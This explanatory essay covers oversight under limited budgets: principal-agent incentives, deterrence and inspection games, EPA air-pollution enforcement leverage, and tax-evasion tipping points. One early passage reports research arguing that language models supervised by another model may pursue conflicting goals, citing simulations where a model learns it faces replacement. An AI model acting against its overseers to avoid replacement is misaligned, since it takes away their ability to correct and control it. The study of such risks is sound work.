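# Designing oversight when the manager's authority is limited: intervention budgets, resistance, rebellion and collapse

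## What limits a manager's authority

Oversight means getting other people, organisations or machines (*agents*) to act as the overseer (the *manager*) wants. The manager may be a regulator, an employer, a government, a ship's captain, or software that assigns work to other software. An *intervention* is any action, such as an inspection, fine, veto or takeover, that uses some of the manager's resources and changes what an agent does or receives. The *intervention budget* is the number of interventions a manager can make in a period, or the total resources it can spend on them. It is seldom large enough to cover every agent. The law, missing information and agents' unwillingness to comply further limit the manager's power. Economists, political scientists and organisation theorists have long studied how to use limited authority. AI researchers have recently begun to study it too, and all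 these fields share a small set of concepts.

### Principals, agents and incentives

Economists call the manager a *principal*. A *principal-agent problem* arises when the manager delegates work to an agent who wants something different and knows something the manager does not. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent who shares the manager's aims needs little watching, and a manager who sees everything can reward or punish exactly what the agent did. In cases of *hidden action*, also known as moral hazard, the manager cannot observe what the agent does once the job has begun. In cases of *hidden information*, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant from the start, as the seller of a used car knows its faults.

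*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard makes a find worth $2,000 with probability 2/3 and one worth $500 otherwise. For a miner who shirks, the odds reverse. The owner can see the gold but not how hard the miner worked. Under a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard and so shirks. The owner may as well set that wage at zero, which leaves an expected profit of $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a $2,000 find and nothing for a smaller one, hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus from 1/3 to 2/3, which is worth about $33 on average. If the effort costs the miner less than that, the miner works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

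The bonus satisfies the *incentive constraint*, which requires that complying be at least as good for the agent as its best way of not complying. The miner in this story has nowhere else to go. Agents who can leave also impose a *participation constraint*, which requires that staying under the manager be at least as good for them as leaving. Al-Najjar and Forman (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Costs of Authority Relationships*, write this constraint as a lower bound on the wage. If a subordinate produces a surplus of 10 and could get 6 elsewhere, and the manager could get 1 without the subordinate, the wage must be between 6 and 9.

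*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that starts from the outcome a manager wants and works back to rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. The manager controls which outcomes are possible and who pays or receives what, but not what the agents know or do. Rauba and colleagues argue that a language model supervising others faces the same problem when it delegates subtasks, because the supervisor may never see the text each model works from and the models' internal computation is hard to interpret. They argue separately that the models' goals may conflict with the supervisor's, and part of their evidence comes from simulations in which a model learns that it faces replacement.

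Theorists usually predict what a set of rules will produce by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The prediction can change when the parties expect to meet again. In *repeated play with discounting*, a payoff one period from now is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Suppose a worker can gain 10 by disobeying once, and the only sanction is dismissal from a job that pays more than the alternatives. With δ at 0.9, an extra 1 in every future period is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today, so a premium of about 1.1 a period is enough to keep the worker obedient. With δ at 0.5, the same stream is worth only 1, so the premium has to be 10. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, calls this premium the "obedience wage premium" and shows that it shrinks as the parties grow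 more patient or deal with each other more often.

### Why anyone obeys

People follow most orders at work without weighing each one. Chester Barnard, the president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, tried to explain why in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it, and that they accept it only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it is consistent with both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that they follow without question. A clerk will file whatever arrives, may balk at a transfer to another town, and will perhaps refuse to falsify the accounts. The zone is wider the more the rewards of belonging to the organisation outweigh the burdens, so an employee who barely finds the job worth having will accept very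 few kinds of order.

Barnard, who wrote as a practitioner, was surprised at "how generally orders are disobeyed", even in the best organisations (Walsh and Brady, 2019, *Chester Barnard revisited*). Walsh and Brady also point out that his 1938 book has no separate account of authority over people who cannot leave, such as soldiers or the citizens of a coercive state, although he knew that employees, unlike them, can quit. He later thought that he had written too much about authority in the book and too little about responsibility, by which he meant the moral commitments that make people keep their word even when nothing forces them to.

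Herbert Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modeled the worker's acceptance of authority. A sales contract fixes in advance what the seller will do, whereas under an employment contract the worker accepts a wage and lets the boss choose the task later from an agreed set. Simon says the boss has authority over the worker if the worker permits the boss to make that choice, a definition Baudry and Tinel (2004) reproduce in *Authority inside the firm*.

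A small example shows what the boss gains from choosing tasks later and why the set of permitted tasks needs a limit. An office will need either translation or bookkeeping next month, with equal probability. The needed task is worth 100 to the boss and the other 40, and either costs the worker 20 in effort. A contract that names translation today is worth 70 to the boss on average, while one that lets the boss choose next month is worth 100. Now add a third task, clearing a flooded basement, which is worth 110 to the boss and costs the worker 90. A boss who pays the same wage regardless will always choose the basement, though it yields a joint gain of 20 instead of 80. The worker will foresee this and either demand a much higher wage or insist that the contract exclude basements. *Use and Abuse of Authority* (2012), an experimental paper, starts from this trade-off between flexibility and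 exploitation. Raith is less sure that exclusion is the right remedy. If the two can still bargain after the order, the worker can pay the boss to withdraw a wasteful one, and under fairly weak conditions it is better to permit any task that is sometimes worth doing.

Theorists disagree more sharply about how voluntary the permission is. Baudry and Tinel contrast Barnard's approach with that of the economist Oliver Hart, who argues that employees obey because the employer owns the machines and can deny them access, which makes acceptance mostly a matter of dependence. Baudry and Tinel respond that employees gain power as they acquire skills and knowledge the employer cannot easily replace. Authority therefore comes in degrees, and a manager can have the right to decide (*formal authority*) without effective control over the decision (*real authority*). On either view, how far an agent will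 follow orders depends on what the agent would lose by refusing.

### The deterrence condition

Many managers, regulators above all, have no employment contract to lean on. They have rules, a chance of catching violators, and a penalty. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the would-be offender as an ordinary decision-maker who breaks a rule if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For an agent who weighs only average money gains, and who gets nothing extra from complying, this reduces to a single line. The agent complies when

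inspection probability × penalty ≥ gain from violating.

Suppose 100 agents can each gain 10 by violating a rule, and the law caps the penalty at 50. The manager chooses whom to inspect at random, and inspections always reveal violations. Deterrence requires an inspection probability of at least 10/50, or 20%, so the manager needs 20 inspections a period. With only 10 inspections, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than the gain of 10, so every self-interested agent violates.

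The drop is this sudden because the agents are identical and inspections are spread evenly among them. If the agents' gains ranged evenly from 0 to 20, 20 inspections would keep the half whose gain is 10 or less in line, and 10 inspections would still keep a quarter in line. If 10 inspections were confined to a known group of 50, each member would face a 20% chance of inspection and that group would stay in line, while the other 50 did as they pleased.

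The example also assumes that each inspection raises the probability of detection by as much as the last. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) instead lets this probability rise with the inspector's resources at a rate that never increases and may fall. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) makes the same assumption of diminishing returns for a wider class of "pressure and resistance games", which also covers corruption and cyber-security. Where returns diminish, the last few percentage points needed to reach the manager's threshold require the most resources.

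### Why not raise the penalty?

Inspections cost money, while raising the penalty appears to cost nothing. In the example, the manager needs only 10 inspections at a penalty of 100, and only one at 1,000. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, reasons that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100, so a higher fine would seem always to deter more. Becker had already concluded that if offenders respond only to the product of probability and punishment, society does best to push the probability towards zero and make the punishment enormous.

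The law may cap the penalty a manager can impose. The agent may also be unable to pay it, and a penalty larger than the agent's wealth deters no more than one equal to it. In Al-Najjar and Forman's model of a workplace, the worst available sanction is to take back the wage. Stigler adds that heavy penalties for small offences remove *marginal deterrence*, the reason to stop at a small offence, because a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal $5,000.

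Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because punishing the innocent narrows the difference in expected losses between complying and violating. Suppose one in ten inspections of honest agents wrongly reports a violation. At 20 inspections, an honest agent expects to lose 1 and a violator 10. The difference of 9 is less than the gain of 10 from violating, so the manager needs 23 inspections to restore compliance. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make each wrongly punished agent lose twenty times as much, and Stigler counts the resulting loss of confidence in the enforcers among the costs of enforcement.

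Offenders do not necessarily respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on state data for seven American felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. He inferred that offenders on balance like risk. If so, halving the inspections and doubling the fine weakens deterrence. The inference is tentative because comparisons between states cannot easily separate deterrence from other differences between them.

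The last limit is on *commitment*, the manager's ability to bind itself to a later act that it would then prefer to skip. If everyone complies, inspections find nothing, and a manager who pays for them will be tempted to stop. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard model. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 3 and a catch brings in 10. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise. Agents violate 30% of the time, just often enough to make inspecting worth its cost. The inspector checks with a probability equal to the agent's gain from a violation divided by the penalty, which is 20% in the running example. Doubling the penalty to 100 lowers the inspection rate to 10% but leaves violations at 30%. A manager who could bind itself to the 20% rate beforehand would have had compliance at the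 original penalty.

### Limits, responses and collapse

These limits on the manager are separate from how agents respond to attempts to control them. Money limits how many inspections the manager can make, the law limits the size of the penalty, and information limits the share of violations that an inspection reveals. If the manager's commitment to carrying out threats is weak, agents will believe only some of them. Agents may also be able to refuse to comply, especially if they act together. In Al-Najjar and Forman's model, punishing a challenger costs the manager more than that subordinate produces. With 100 subordinates worth 10 each and a cost of 25 per punishment, a manager that can go back on its word gives in once 40 of them challenge at the same time. Paying subordinates more than they could earn elsewhere gives each one something to lose, and so a reason to leave the challenging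 to others.

*Resistance* is any response by agents that reduces the effect of control. The most familiar kind is evasion. If an agent in the running example can pay 2 to halve the chance of detection, then even at 20 inspections a violation costs only 5 + 2 = 7 on average, so it is profitable again. Agents may also withhold effort by doing only what the rule demands. Agents who give less when a manager controls them than when the manager trusts them show *control aversion*. Agents may exit once the participation constraint fails, or join in *rebellion* to remove or overpower the manager.

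*Collapse* is a lasting fall to low compliance or low output that the usual level of intervention cannot reverse. When the manager of the 100 agents cuts inspections from 20 to 10, everyone violates, but this is not a collapse because restoring the other 10 inspections makes everyone comply again. In a collapse, something keeps compliance or output low, whether a *tipping point*, beyond which decline causes further decline, or *hysteresis*, where restoring compliance takes a larger budget than maintaining it would have taken.

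In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, citizens and inspectors copy whoever did better instead of calculating what to do. In moderately sized groups, high penalties then tend to drive out violation, contrary to the equilibrium result. The extreme case arises when inspectors are very few and violation starts out rare. The inspectors find too little violation to make inspecting worthwhile, and soon all of them stop. Violation then spreads to every citizen, whatever the penalty. Neither inspection nor compliance ever returns, because pure imitators cannot take up a practice that nobody around them follows.

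## Air pollution enforcement with capped fines

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, limits what factories, refineries and power plants may emit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the framework, and state agencies do most of the enforcement. By Becker's condition, a plant complies only if the chance of punishment times the fine is at least the cost of complying. The economist Winston Harrington collected evidence in 1988 that expected fines were far below that cost. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, repeats the figures for Connecticut. In an average year, regulators there issued notices for 800 violations and fined the violator in 21 of those cases, with an average fine of $221. A plant that received a notice could therefore expect to pay about $6. Yet firms seemed to comply most of the time, which economists now call the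 *Harrington paradox*.

The official records may explain part of the puzzle, because regulators list a plant as compliant unless they have shown that it is not. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress, that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study estimated that 65% of industrial sources were in violation, but only 11% of the time. Even if actual compliance is well below the official rates, $6 explains very little of it.

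Regulators often could not raise the fine. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that many states cap it by law, for instance at $5,000 a day. Companies can also lower the effective cap by moving their riskiest operations into a subsidiary with too few assets to pay a large fine.

### Harrington's model

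Harrington's explanation was that plants care about how the regulator will treat them later as well as today's fine. Suppose the regulator sorts plants into two groups. It inspects a plant in group 1 with probability p₁ and fines a violator F₁. In group 2, the inspection probability p₂ and the fine F₂ are both higher. Inspectors who catch a group 1 plant in violation move it to group 2. If they find a group 2 plant in compliance, they return it to group 1 with probability u. Complying costs the plant c each period, and δ discounts future costs as before.

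Plants with very low costs always comply in this model, and plants with very high costs never do. Those in between violate while they are in group 1 and comply while they are in group 2. For such a plant, let V₁ and V₂ stand for the total discounted cost of starting in each group:

V₁ = p₁F₁ + δ[p₁V₂ + (1 − p₁)V₁]

V₂ = c + δ[p₂uV₁ + (1 − p₂u)V₂]

In group 1 the plant pays the expected fine and then either moves to group 2 or stays in group 1. In group 2 it pays for compliance and is released with probability p₂u.

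Now let the plant consider a single violation in group 2. It would save c, but it would face an expected fine of p₂F₂ and forfeit its chance of release. Complying is at least as good when

c ≤ p₂F₂ + δp₂u(V₂ − V₁).

Becker's condition has only the first term on the right. The second is the value of a chance to return to lighter treatment, and the extra compliance it buys goes by the name of *enforcement leverage*. To find its size, subtract the equation for V₁ from the one for V₂, which gives

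V₂ − V₁ = (c − p₁F₁) / (1 − δ + δp₁ + δp₂u).

Putting this into the condition and rearranging, the plant complies in group 2 as long as

c ≤ p₂F₂ + δp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − δ + δp₁).

Leverage therefore grows with the gap between the two expected fines, with the odds of release and with the plant's patience. The plant complies in group 1 only if c is no more than p₁F₁, so plants with middling costs, somewhat perversely, pollute when they are in good standing and comply when they are not.

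### The same ten inspections

In the earlier example, 100 agents each gain 10 by violating and face a maximum fine of 50. Ten inspections spread evenly made the expected fine 5, so everyone violated. Suppose the manager now puts 40 agents in group 1 and 60 in group 2, with the same fine for both. It spends one inspection a period on group 1 and nine on group 2, so the inspection probabilities are 2.5% and 15%. All 40 agents in group 1 violate, and the one who is inspected moves to group 2. If all 60 agents in group 2 comply, the nine inspections there find nine compliant agents. With u at 1/9, one of them returns to group 1 on average, so the group sizes stay the same.

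The 60 agents comply if they are patient. With δ at 0.99, an agent gains about 171 from being in group 1 rather than group 2. A violation in group 2 saves 10 and brings an expected fine of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, which would not deter anyone by itself. But the violator also gives up a one-in-sixty chance of release, worth about 2.8, which raises the expected loss to 10.3, just enough to deter the violation. The same fine and ten inspections now keep 60 agents compliant instead of none. Confining all ten inspections to a fixed group would have kept 50 compliant.

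The manager can even waive the fine in group 1, which makes group 1 more attractive and strengthens the incentive to earn a way back to it. Then nobody ever pays a fine, because nobody in group 2 violates. An outsider would see 60% compliance and a regulator that lets off every violator it catches, which is roughly the pattern Harrington wanted to explain.

The scheme depends heavily on the agents' patience. With δ at 0.9, the chance of release is worth less than 1, and group 2 stops complying. The scheme also assumes the agents are alike. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results rest on identical firms whose costs the regulator knows, and may not hold when the regulator doesn't know those costs. If 20 of the 100 agents gained 15 from a violation, they would violate in group 2 as well and never leave it. Three of the ten inspections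 each period would go to them without changing their conduct.

A harsher version, Greenberg's (1984) tax model, adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no one can leave. This can reduce violations dramatically. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes report violations that didn't happen, every firm eventually lands in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period.

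People respond to leverage, though less sharply than the formula implies. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the part of the firm. The fines were 50 in group 1 and 300 in group 2, the inspection rates were 20% and 50%, and each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, which stands in for a δ of 0.9. With these numbers, a firm in group 2 should comply at costs up to 172.5 if a clean inspection gives it a 10% chance of release, and up to 352.5 if the chance is 90%. At a cost of 200, everyone in group 2 should therefore have violated when the chance of release was 10%, and no one when it was 90%. The actual violation rates were 49% and 37%, respectively. At a cost of 375, where violating was the better choice in both cases, raising the chance of release from 10% to 90% still lowered violations from 81% to 64%.

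Cason and Gangadharan's explanation is that people make errors, and make fewer of them when errors are expensive. They found no sign that dislike of risk was responsible. In the 100-agent example, which runs the scheme at its theoretical limit, complying beats violating by only 0.3, so people who err this way would violate nearly as often as they complied. A safer margin would require more inspections or a smaller group 2.

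### High priority violators

The EPA's practice resembles Harrington's scheme with three groups instead of two: plants in compliance, ordinary violators, and *high priority violators* (HPVs). Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, measured the value of the third group. A plant becomes an HPV through a serious violation or through repeated ones. It then faces more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and can leave only after resolving every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have made it an HPV. Average fines are about 13 times as high for HPVs as for ordinary violators, while the pollution damage they cause is only about 1.7 times as high.

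In 2011, workers at a large Texas refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open. The pipeline leaked benzene and other compounds, and the refinery became a high-priority violator (HPV). In 2012 it had a small release like ones it had had before, but this time the regulator doubled the fine because of its HPV status. More releases and fines followed. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and monitoring, and by 2013 it was back under ordinary scrutiny.

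Blundell and colleagues could not directly observe what compliance costs a plant, so they inferred it from when plants chose to invest in pollution control, using records of 107,705 plants in seven industrial sectors between 2007 and 2013. They first estimated how likely a plant with a given record was to face an inspection, a fine or a change of status. From this they could calculate how much future enforcement each plant would avoid by investing. If a plant invests only when it would avoid a lot of enforcement, it must find investment expensive.

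They then solved the plant's decision problem for a large grid of possible costs and searched for the mix of plant types that best reproduced the data. For the most common type, which makes up 44% of plants, an investment is as costly as a $450,000 fine, an inspection is as costly as a $37,400 fine, and each quarter spent as an HPV is as costly as a further $5,600 fine.

Using these costs, they simulated a regulator that fines all violators in the same region, industry and class of potential harm equally, regardless of status. If total fines stay the same, air pollution damage rises 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter, and the share of plants with HPV status rises from 1.4% to 31%. If the regulator raises fines enough to return damage to its original level, average fines rise 519%, from $320 to $1,980 per plant per quarter.

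The 164% assumes that total fines stay fixed while violations multiply, so the same total covers nearly seven times as many violators, and the average fine per violator drops from about $6,500 a quarter to about $1,000. That assumption fits a regulator that can collect only so much in fines, whether for political reasons or because it has too few lawyers. The 519% better measures what escalation saves for a regulator that could fine more if it had to. The 519% is less precise, though. The 90% confidence interval for the average fine runs from $1,465 to $6,750, all far above $320.

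Both simulations flatten the fines and remove the separate cost of HPV status, but inspectors still visit violators more often than other plants. Blundell and colleagues could not vary the inspection rule because they could not know what violations a different rule would have uncovered. Their figures therefore leave out any effect of targeting inspections, which accounted for the entire effect in the 100-agent example.

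Steeper escalation would gain little, since doubling the fines for HPVs lowers damage by only 3.3%. The evidence leans against Raymond's point about firms that differ, because escalation was worth more when the model allowed plants to have different costs. A plausible reason is that plants with cheap remedies invest while they are still ordinary violators and fines are low, which leaves the high fines for plants that will not invest without them.

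### Florida raises its penalties

These are simulations, and they assume that plants correctly foresee how regulators will behave. A policy change in Florida allowed a more direct test. In June 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's environmental agency and found its penalties for high priority violations inadequate. The state agency then raised penalties for those violators but treated ordinary violators much as before. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared Florida's plants before and after the review with plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina.

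Relative to the other states, non-compliance fell by about 31% among plants with a history of high priority violations and by about 43% among plants that had only ever been ordinary violators. The second result matters for Harrington's argument because penalties for ordinary violations had hardly changed. Those plants apparently responded to the penalties they would face if they committed more serious violations. Emissions of harmful pollutants across all Florida plants fell by roughly 31%.

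The cause is less certain than the effect. Penalties rose in Florida and fell elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the size of the treatment is somewhat uncertain. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of plants fearing future scrutiny from the direct effect of one class of violation becoming more expensive. Blundell did find larger improvements among plants that probably had higher compliance costs, as Harrington's model predicts, but the evidence varied with the comparison group and the proxy used for cost.

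Publicity may work alongside fines. The EPA once kept an internal watch list of HPVs that were slow to resolve their violations, and from late 2011 it published some of the names. Mary Evans, in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016), estimates that going on the list lowered a plant's probability of violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. The EPA dropped the list in 2014.

### Bargaining across violations

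Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman explain the paradox without any movement between groups. In *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), they argue that an agency may tolerate violations in some places in return for compliance in others. In Heyes's example, a firm has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the law caps the fine at 10 per plant. If the agency detects and punishes every violation, neither plant complies, because the firm would rather pay 20 in fines than 30 in compliance costs. If the agency instead offers to overlook one plant in return for compliance at the other, the firm accepts, since 15 is less than 20. Compliance rises from zero to half, and the firm pays no fines.

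The deal can also reduce compliance. If compliance cost 8 at each plant, the firm would comply at both under strict enforcement, but at only one if the agency offered to overlook the other. An agency that does not know its firms' costs has to guess whether most of them would comply more or less under the deal.

Both explanations fit low fines and high compliance, and both could apply at once, since the EPA deals with the same firms year after year and usually over several plants or pollutants. In Harrington's explanation, the regulator's leniency should depend on the plant's own past record, while in Heyes and Rickman's it should depend on the firm's present conduct elsewhere. The Florida results somewhat favour Harrington's explanation, since plants responded to a change in how the state treated worse offenders, but they do not show that bargaining is rare.

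Both theories imply that private lawsuits against polluters, which American law allows, can undermine the regulator's work. If the regulator bargains by letting known violators off, a citizen who sues them takes away the leniency it was offering. Heyes concludes that private suits, though they add enforcement, could lower compliance and harm the environment.

### Violations that pay

Leverage can work only on plants whose costs are below the threshold, and the costs of some of the largest polluters seem to be well above it. In *Profiting from Pollution* (2023), Atkinson examined 845 civil cases that the federal government brought under the Clean Air Act and found that in 36% of them, the violator profited from the violation even after paying its penalty.

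The calculation follows the EPA's own method. Suppose a company should have installed a scrubber in 2000 for about $708,000, but installed it in 2010 for $1 million. To have $1 million in 2010, the company needed to invest only about $426,000 in 2000. The $282,000 difference, compounded at the company's cost of capital, grows to about $662,000 by 2010. The EPA's stated policy is that a penalty should take away at least that much.

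In practice, penalties are often smaller than what violators gain, and the shortfall is worst in the biggest cases. Penalties totaled $961 million against gains of $4.15 billion, so they would have had to be 4.3 times as large to remove the profit. The copper producer ASARCO, which settled in 2015 over a smelter in Arizona, gained about $32.6 million from delay and paid $13.5 million in penalties and local projects. Atkinson's estimates of the gains are probably low, because they exclude the time before the EPA referred each case to the Department of Justice.

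In every case where the violation was profitable, the EPA had the authority to demand a larger penalty, so the legal cap was not the obstacle. ASARCO's penalty could have reached almost $139 million. Atkinson thinks the most likely reason the agency didn't demand more is that officials with few resources settle for small penalties to stop the pollution sooner, since a company facing a huge fine will fight it in court for years. This is a failure of commitment, because a reputation for taking away all the profit would deter the next violator, but the agency does better in each single case by settling.

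The 36% applies to cases serious enough to reach federal court, so it does not contradict high compliance among plants in general. It also leaves out the cost of the scrutiny that follows a violation, on which leverage entirely depends. But if Blundell and colleagues are right that inspections and HPV status cost tens of thousands of dollars, that cost is trivial for a plant that needs a $150 million upgrade. Such plants look like Harrington's high-cost type, which complies only when forced. They also do most of the harm, so a scheme that works on nine plants in ten can still miss much of the pollution. By the EPA's estimates, settling the profitable violations cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 2.7 million tons a year, against 0.3 million for the unprofitable ones.

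All of this evidence predates the federal government's change of course in 2025. In March of that year, the EPA's enforcement office told its staff not to shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or the law expressly required it. How much plants change their behaviour will depend on whether they now expect the harshest sanctions to be milder.

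In Harrington's model, if the 100 agents came to expect fines 5% lower, the 60 in group 2 would stop complying. Inspectors would still catch violators in group 1, nobody would earn release from group 2, and eventually all 100 would be in group 2, where ten inspections give each agent only a 10% chance of a visit. Raising the fine back to 50 would not then restore compliance. The manager would first have to send 40 known violators back to group 1, so that nine inspections could again be enough to make the other 60 comply.

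## Tax enforcement funded by taxpayers

In the air pollution example, the manager had ten inspections per period regardless of how many plants complied. A tax authority's budget may not be fixed in this way, because its money comes from the people it polices. When more of them evade tax, revenue falls, the authority can afford less enforcement, and evasion becomes safer. Fare inspectors who depend on ticket sales and fisheries patrols that depend on licence fees have the same problem.

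In *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026) work out when this feedback produces a tipping point and how much it then costs to recover. They reduce the problem to a single choice between paying and evading, which makes it simple enough to solve exactly.

### Imitation and the shrinking budget

Payers and evaders enjoy the same public services, so all an evader gains is the tax he or she keeps. Measured in years of tax, that is 1 a year. Against this stands the risk of detection, after which the evader pays a sanction F and goes back to paying tax. Let c be the fraction of people who pay and D the share of revenue that the authority spends on enforcement. With the efficiency that Meacci and colleagues assume, an evader's yearly risk of detection is Dc. If everyone pays and enforcement takes 2% of revenue, the risk is 2%. If only half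 of them pay, the same 2% share buys half as much enforcement, and the risk drops to 1%. On average, then, evading beats paying by

1 − FDc.

People in the model imitate each other instead of calculating this. About once a year, each person compares outcomes with one other person picked at random. If the other person made the opposite choice and did better, the first one switches with probability λ times the difference. Meacci and colleagues set λ at 0.1, so if a payer meets an evader who is better off by half a year's tax, the payer has a 5% chance of switching to evasion. Another 1% of evaders a year (μ = 0.01) stop evading for their own reasons. Imitation is a reasonable starting point because real taxpayers have only a vague idea of the chance of an audit and learn about it largely from the people around them.

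Together, these flows make the number of evaders grow each year at the rate

g = λc(1 − FDc) − μ − Dc.

The first term represents the payers each evader converts. It contains c because an evader can convert only someone who still pays. The other two terms represent the evaders who give up and the evaders the authority detects.

### The cost of keeping compliance and of restoring it

Suppose almost everyone pays, so that c is close to 1. A few evaders will die out if g is negative at that point, which requires

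D > (λ − μ) / (1 + λF).

With a sanction of 30 years of tax, the right-hand side is 0.09/4, or 2.25% of revenue. Meacci and colleagues state budgets as a share of the common wealth, the pool that collects taxes and funds public spending. In those units, the figure is 2.30%.

Evasion is still profitable at this budget. The expected sanction is 30 × 0.0225 = 0.675 of a year's tax, less than the year's tax that the evader saves. Becker's condition, that the expected sanction at least match the tax saved, would require a budget of 3.33% of revenue. The smaller budget can still keep evasion from growing because people copy each other slowly. Every 100 evaders convert 3.25 payers a year, while 1 evader gives up and the authority detects another 2.25.

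Now suppose compliance has already collapsed. To bring it back from any starting point, the authority needs g to be negative at every level of compliance. Written out in powers of c, g is −λFDc² + (λ − D)c − μ, an upside-down parabola, and it stays below zero if

(λ − D)² < 4λFDμ.

With the same sanction of 30 years of tax, this requires 3.51% of revenue, or 3.64% of common wealth. The system therefore shows hysteresis, and rescuing it takes a budget 58% larger than preventing the collapse would have.

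When the budget is between 2.30% and 3.64%, the outcome depends on how many people comply at the start. With a budget of 3.1%, the tipping point is about 59% compliance. If a scandal or a recession leaves 65% of people paying, compliance recovers by itself, but if it leaves 55% paying, compliance falls to about 19% and stays there. It stays above zero because evaders have fewer payers left to convert, while a few evaders keep going back to paying.

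The equations assume a very large population, so Meacci and colleagues also simulated populations of 1,000 and 10,000 to check whether both outcomes still occurred. In these simulations, payers also start evading at a small rate without copying anyone, which moves the two thresholds to 2.74% and 3.72%. With a budget of 3.2%, populations that began with 5% evaders stayed compliant, and those that began with 60% collapsed.

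In another run they lowered the budget very slowly from 6% to 1% and then raised it again. Compliance collapsed when the budget reached about 2.3% and recovered only at about 4.2%. Both figures lie outside the range between the thresholds because people take a long time to change their behaviour even after the budget has crossed a threshold. An authority that cuts its budget until it sees evasion rise will therefore have cut too far.

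### Why stronger sanctions create a tipping point

A larger sanction increases the effect of each detection, so the authority needs fewer of them. Both budgets fall, but the maintenance budget falls faster.

| Sanction (years of tax) | Budget that maintains compliance (% of common wealth) | Budget that rescues it (%) | Rescue as a multiple of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8.70 | 8.70 | 1.0 |
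| 10 | 4.71 | 5.67 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.30 | 3.64 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 2.1 |

The multiple keeps rising with the sanction but never exceeds about 2.8. When the sanction is 1.25 years of tax or less, compliance returns at the same budget at which it was lost.

The 1.25 comes from the growth rate of evaders, c[λ(1 − FDc) − D] − μ, in a society that is just at its maintenance budget. If compliance falls by one percentage point, evaders have slightly fewer payers to convert, which lowers their growth rate by about 0.0001. The authority also has slightly less money, so the expected sanction falls, which raises the growth rate. With a sanction of 30 years, this increase is about 0.0007, so compliance keeps falling. With a sanction of 1.25 years, it is 0.0001, and the two effects cancel. The increase is larger with the longer sanction because losing money then weakens deterrence more.

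Enforcement without a sanction, where detection only makes the evader start paying again, never creates a tipping point in this model. Detections and conversions both fall in proportion to compliance, so their ratio stays constant. Meacci and colleagues warn that this result depends on having only two kinds of people. If the rich paid more tax than the poor, revenue would no longer be proportional to the number of payers, and enforcement alone might produce hysteresis.

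Education can create a tipping point too. Meacci and colleagues let the authority spend part of its budget teaching people that evasion is wrong, which makes evading less attractive. Without any sanctions, an even split between education and enforcement maintains compliance at a cost of 4.5% of common wealth, compared with 9.9% for enforcement alone. But taxes also fund the education, so its effect fades when compliance falls. The cheapest split puts the society in the range where compliance does not recover from a large enough shock.

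### Cost against resilience

A larger sanction lowers the authority's costs but makes it harder to recover from shocks. Meacci and colleagues suggest that the authority decide how large a rescue budget it could tolerate, as a multiple of the maintenance budget, and then pick the largest sanction that respects the limit. If the rescue budget can be no larger than the maintenance budget, the sanction is 1.25 years of tax and maintenance costs 8.70% of common wealth. If it can be twice as large, the sanction can be 80 years of tax and maintenance costs 1.01%.

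The multiple overstates the trade-off. With the 80-year sanction, the rescue budget is 2.04%. If the authority always spent slightly more than that, there would be no stable collapsed state, and the authority would still spend less than a quarter of what the mild sanction requires. The case for mild sanctions therefore depends on doubting that the authority will keep spending twice what it seems to need. That doubt is often justified, because when nearly everyone pays, half the enforcement budget looks like waste. In any case, few people could pay 80 years of tax at once.

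An authority could also estimate the maintenance budget more reliably than the rescue budget. At a sanction of 30 years, a 10% error in the speed of imitation changes the maintenance budget by less than 4% but the rescue budget by 10%. Nobody has measured that speed for tax evasion, so the maintenance budget is the safer number to plan with.

### How long a rescue takes

A budget just above the rescue threshold eventually restores compliance, but extremely slowly. At the threshold, conversions exactly balance detections and departures when 31% of people pay. With a budget 1% higher, evaders leave only slightly faster than new ones arrive, and near that point their number falls by about one in 5,000 a year. Meacci and colleagues calculate that halving the number of evaders from there would take about 490 years. With a budget 10% above the threshold, it would take about 120 years. Near the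 threshold, the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the excess, so quadrupling the excess halves the time.

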